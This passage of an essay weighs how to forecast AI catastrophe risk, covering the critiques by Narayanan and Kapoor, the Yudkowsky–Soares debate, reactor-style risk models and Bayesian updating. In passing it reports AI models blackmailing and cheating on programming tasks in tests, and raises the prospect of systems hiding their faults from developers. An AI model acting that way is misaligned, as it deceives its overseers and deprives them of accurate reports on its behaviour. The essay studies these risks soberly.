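Luck changes the score on any single event by a few tenths, and averaging over more events reduces its effect only slowly. It would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better, or about a hundred million with logarithmic scoring.

Checking only the events that a forecaster put at 1% could reveal whether the forecaster exaggerates rare risks, although Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect this. If about 0.5% of those events happened, a few thousand of them would be enough to expose the error, which means a few hundred thousand forecasts in all. If the true risks were one in a million, about 300 such events would be enough, by the rule of three. But somebody who estimates ordinary rare events well could still be badly wrong about AI, so the lack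 of a reference class remains the stronger objection.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting, and people who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it. They leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict AI have to prove their case. Yet they also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader objected that if nobody can forecast the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it.

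Another reader pointed out that the question is unclear unless it specifies which precautions to assume. The risk from asteroids has a natural baseline, which is the chance of disaster if nobody tries to deflect one. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. Two people who answer 1% and 10% may differ only because they assume different precautions.

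Defenders of numerical estimates reply that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one. Numbers at least let other people check whether someone's opinions are consistent. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, but would raise it to one in 1,000 if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. If the sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance, their own estimates imply that the risk today is at least 1% of one in 1,000, or one in 100,000, which is ten times their first figure.

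Defenders also point to Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Forecasters on the website Metaculus together put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, while commentators contradicted each other in the press. That was a good forecast, but countries have invaded each other many times before, so it supports putting numbers on events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as the cyberattack, much more than putting numbers on extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of milestones in AI.

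### Could any evidence count against the warnings?

In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AI trained by methods like today's will develop strange goals of its own, and will kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that no observation could prove this theory wrong. (All three are founders of Mechanize, an AI company, and say their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.)

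Yudkowsky and Soares offer six kinds of misbehaviour as evidence that AIs have "alien" drives, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that people do such things too, so the list fits human drives better than alien ones. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss friendly behaviour as a product of training. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

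They are right that a theory predicts very little if it would be confirmed by any misbehaviour. But explaining misbehaviour by "human drives" has the same weakness, because people have done almost everything. The cookies are also a poor comparison, because office workers have eaten millions of harmless cookies, whereas nobody has yet seen how an AI system behaves once people can no longer stop it.

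Barnett and colleagues also doubt that people will get only one try at making AI safe. There are many stages between a helpless system and one that could defeat everybody, and developers can find and correct faults at each. This has worked reasonably well so far, but it would stop working if systems learned to hide their faults before becoming dangerous.

Readers answered the main charge by saying that an argument can be sound before anyone can test it, and that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. Both points are true, but they leave little that could change a believer's mind. If only strong systems turn on people, good behaviour today is hardly evidence against the theory. Wiener and Omohundro, however, described behaviour that researchers could look for in weaker systems, and researchers found some of it. The charge is therefore strong against the near-certainty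 in the book's title, but much weaker against the claim that AI could be dangerous.

### Borrowing from reactor safety

Some researchers have begun to build the kind of model Cowen asked for. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attempts to cause harm by the chance that every step of an attempt succeeds and by the damage a successful attempt causes. They developed the method for cyberattacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 criminal groups each launch five attacks a year, 10% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected damage is $200 million a year. If AI attracts 50 more groups, lets each group launch eight attacks a year and raises the success rate to 15%, the expected damage triples to $600 million a year.

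Murray and colleagues use several tools from nuclear practice, including event and fault trees, structured interviews with experts, and Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the inputs at random many times and was also used by NASA's ozone modellers. Their figures for attacks without AI come partly from past incidents, but the effect of AI is estimated by experts. The experts look at a task from a hacking test and estimate how likely an attack step would be to succeed if the attackers had a model only just able to do that task.

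One such model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five experts. Its answers were closer to those of one group of human experts than to those of another, which doesn't show that either group was right. To test a human reviewer, they secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer.

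Analysts who use this kind of model normally add a term for routes to disaster that nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues set that term to zero for simplicity, so their method leaves those routes out, which is also the main weakness of reactor studies. They also warn that the method probably underestimates extreme losses. It starts from a record of past incidents that didn't involve AI, and no such record exists for loss of control over AI.

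In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list what such models still lack. They took inspiration from Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study but point out that engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas people can use a general-purpose AI system for almost anything. Most current models also treat all their inputs as independent, even though a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that may depend on each other. This is a bad assumption because an AI system good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection.

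The workshop's participants thought many current models might give only a lower limit on the risk, because they cover a small part of what could go wrong. Researchers can't check the models against a catastrophe, because none has occurred, but they can test some of the parts. For example, they can give novice hackers a task with and without help from AI, and compare the difference with the experts' estimate. As with Gryphon's study of laboratory accidents, the results may be more useful for comparing precautions than for estimating the total risk.

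In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University, questions whether experts should give a single probability at all. He uses a branch of mathematics that separates randomness from ignorance. For example, suppose a die has three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. The three hidden faces could also have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. Going only by the visible faces, the probability is 1/3.

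An expert who gives extinction a 25% chance may have a lot of evidence, a quarter of it pointing to extinction, or almost no evidence either way. Lohn therefore wants officials to also ask how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen and how strong it is that it won't.

Lohn's arithmetic depends on judgement. He combines the views of two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they leave the rest of their certainty unassigned, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, it is only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling disagreement. Lohn accepts that the experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable".

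### How much should a strong argument change someone's mind?

Lohn describes a study in which people worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, while sceptics put it at 0.1%. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter. If $p$ is the starting probability and the evidence is $K$ times likelier when the claim is true than when it is false, the new probability $p'$ follows from

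$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=K\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The evidence here is that someone has found an argument this strong. A starting probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. If such an argument is five times as likely to exist when the danger is real as when it is not, the odds become 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%. If it is 50 times as likely, the odds become 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%.

| Starting probability | After an argument with a ratio of 5 | After an argument with a ratio of 50 |
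|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 34% |
| 10% | 36% | 85% |

Suppose ten of 1,000 new technologies would cause a disaster, and people find a strong argument for danger in five of those ten. If they also find one for 10% of the harmless technologies, there are 99 false warnings and five correct ones. If they find one for only 1%, there are about ten false warnings and five correct ones. People who all think the argument for AI risk is strong may still disagree about AI because they have different views of how often equally strong arguments turn out to be wrong.

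Nobody can calculate the ratio from past cases, because there is no full list of dangerous and harmless technologies. But past cases do show that experts can argue persuasively for a danger that doesn't exist. The biologists who feared ordinary gene cloning knew their subject as well as anyone, and Drexler took 18 years to withdraw a key premise of grey goo. Deane and Boisjoly were right, but they had seen damage as well as a mechanism. Loose concepts, which Garfinkel complained about, also make it easier to argue for something false. A ratio of 50 therefore looks too high for the abstract argument about AI on its own. A ratio of 1, which would mean ignoring the argument, looks too low, because the Franck Report and others reasoned correctly about dangers that nobody had yet seen.

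Evidence from tests of AI models should raise the estimated risk of catastrophe, but perhaps not by much. Suppose researchers had a 90% chance of seeing models cheat and blackmail if a catastrophe lay ahead, and a 60% chance if it didn't, because imperfect training would often produce such behaviour anyway. That likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise a 1% estimate to only about 1.5%. Two independent arguments, each with a ratio of 5, would raise the same 1% to about 20%, but a second argument that just restated the first would add nothing.

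Warnings that proved wrong don't necessarily discredit later ones. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) describes a doctor who warns a patient against taking 100 mg of an experimental drug. If the patient takes it without harm and keeps raising the dose, the doctor may be wrong several times before being right. Those failures count more against the doctor the more confident the doctor was. If the doctor had said the risk was 10% at each of five doses, the patient would have a 59% chance of getting through all five unharmed. If the doctor had said 90% each time, that chance would be one in 100,000, and the patient would have good reason to stop trusting the doctor.

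### What a small probability can justify

A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage. A system for reporting near misses costs $1 billion and cuts the risk by a tenth, while a long halt to AI development costs $2 trillion and removes the risk entirely. The reporting system is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.01%, but the halt is worth it only if the risk is above 2%. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and someone who thinks it is 5% should therefore both support the reporting system, but only the second should support the halt.

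Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. One of their readers replied that policies should also work if the risk is high. If the risk were 34%, a reporting system would reduce it only to about 31%, so modest precautions aren't always enough.

The calculation also depends on how bad extinction would be. Some people count everyone who might ever live, in which case even a one-in-a-billion risk could justify a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is a reason to believe in God. They are right to distrust this reasoning, because a halt might also slightly increase some other risk of extinction, for example by delaying a defence against an engineered virus. Nobody can estimate such tiny effects well enough to know whether a halt would reduce the overall risk.

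Precautions that require little sacrifice are especially valuable when they also produce evidence. The biologists' moratorium of 1974 was brief, and the mouse experiments that followed showed that one of their main fears was exaggerated. Near-miss reports and tests of AI systems could similarly show whether some steps in the argument about AI risk are exaggerated or sound.
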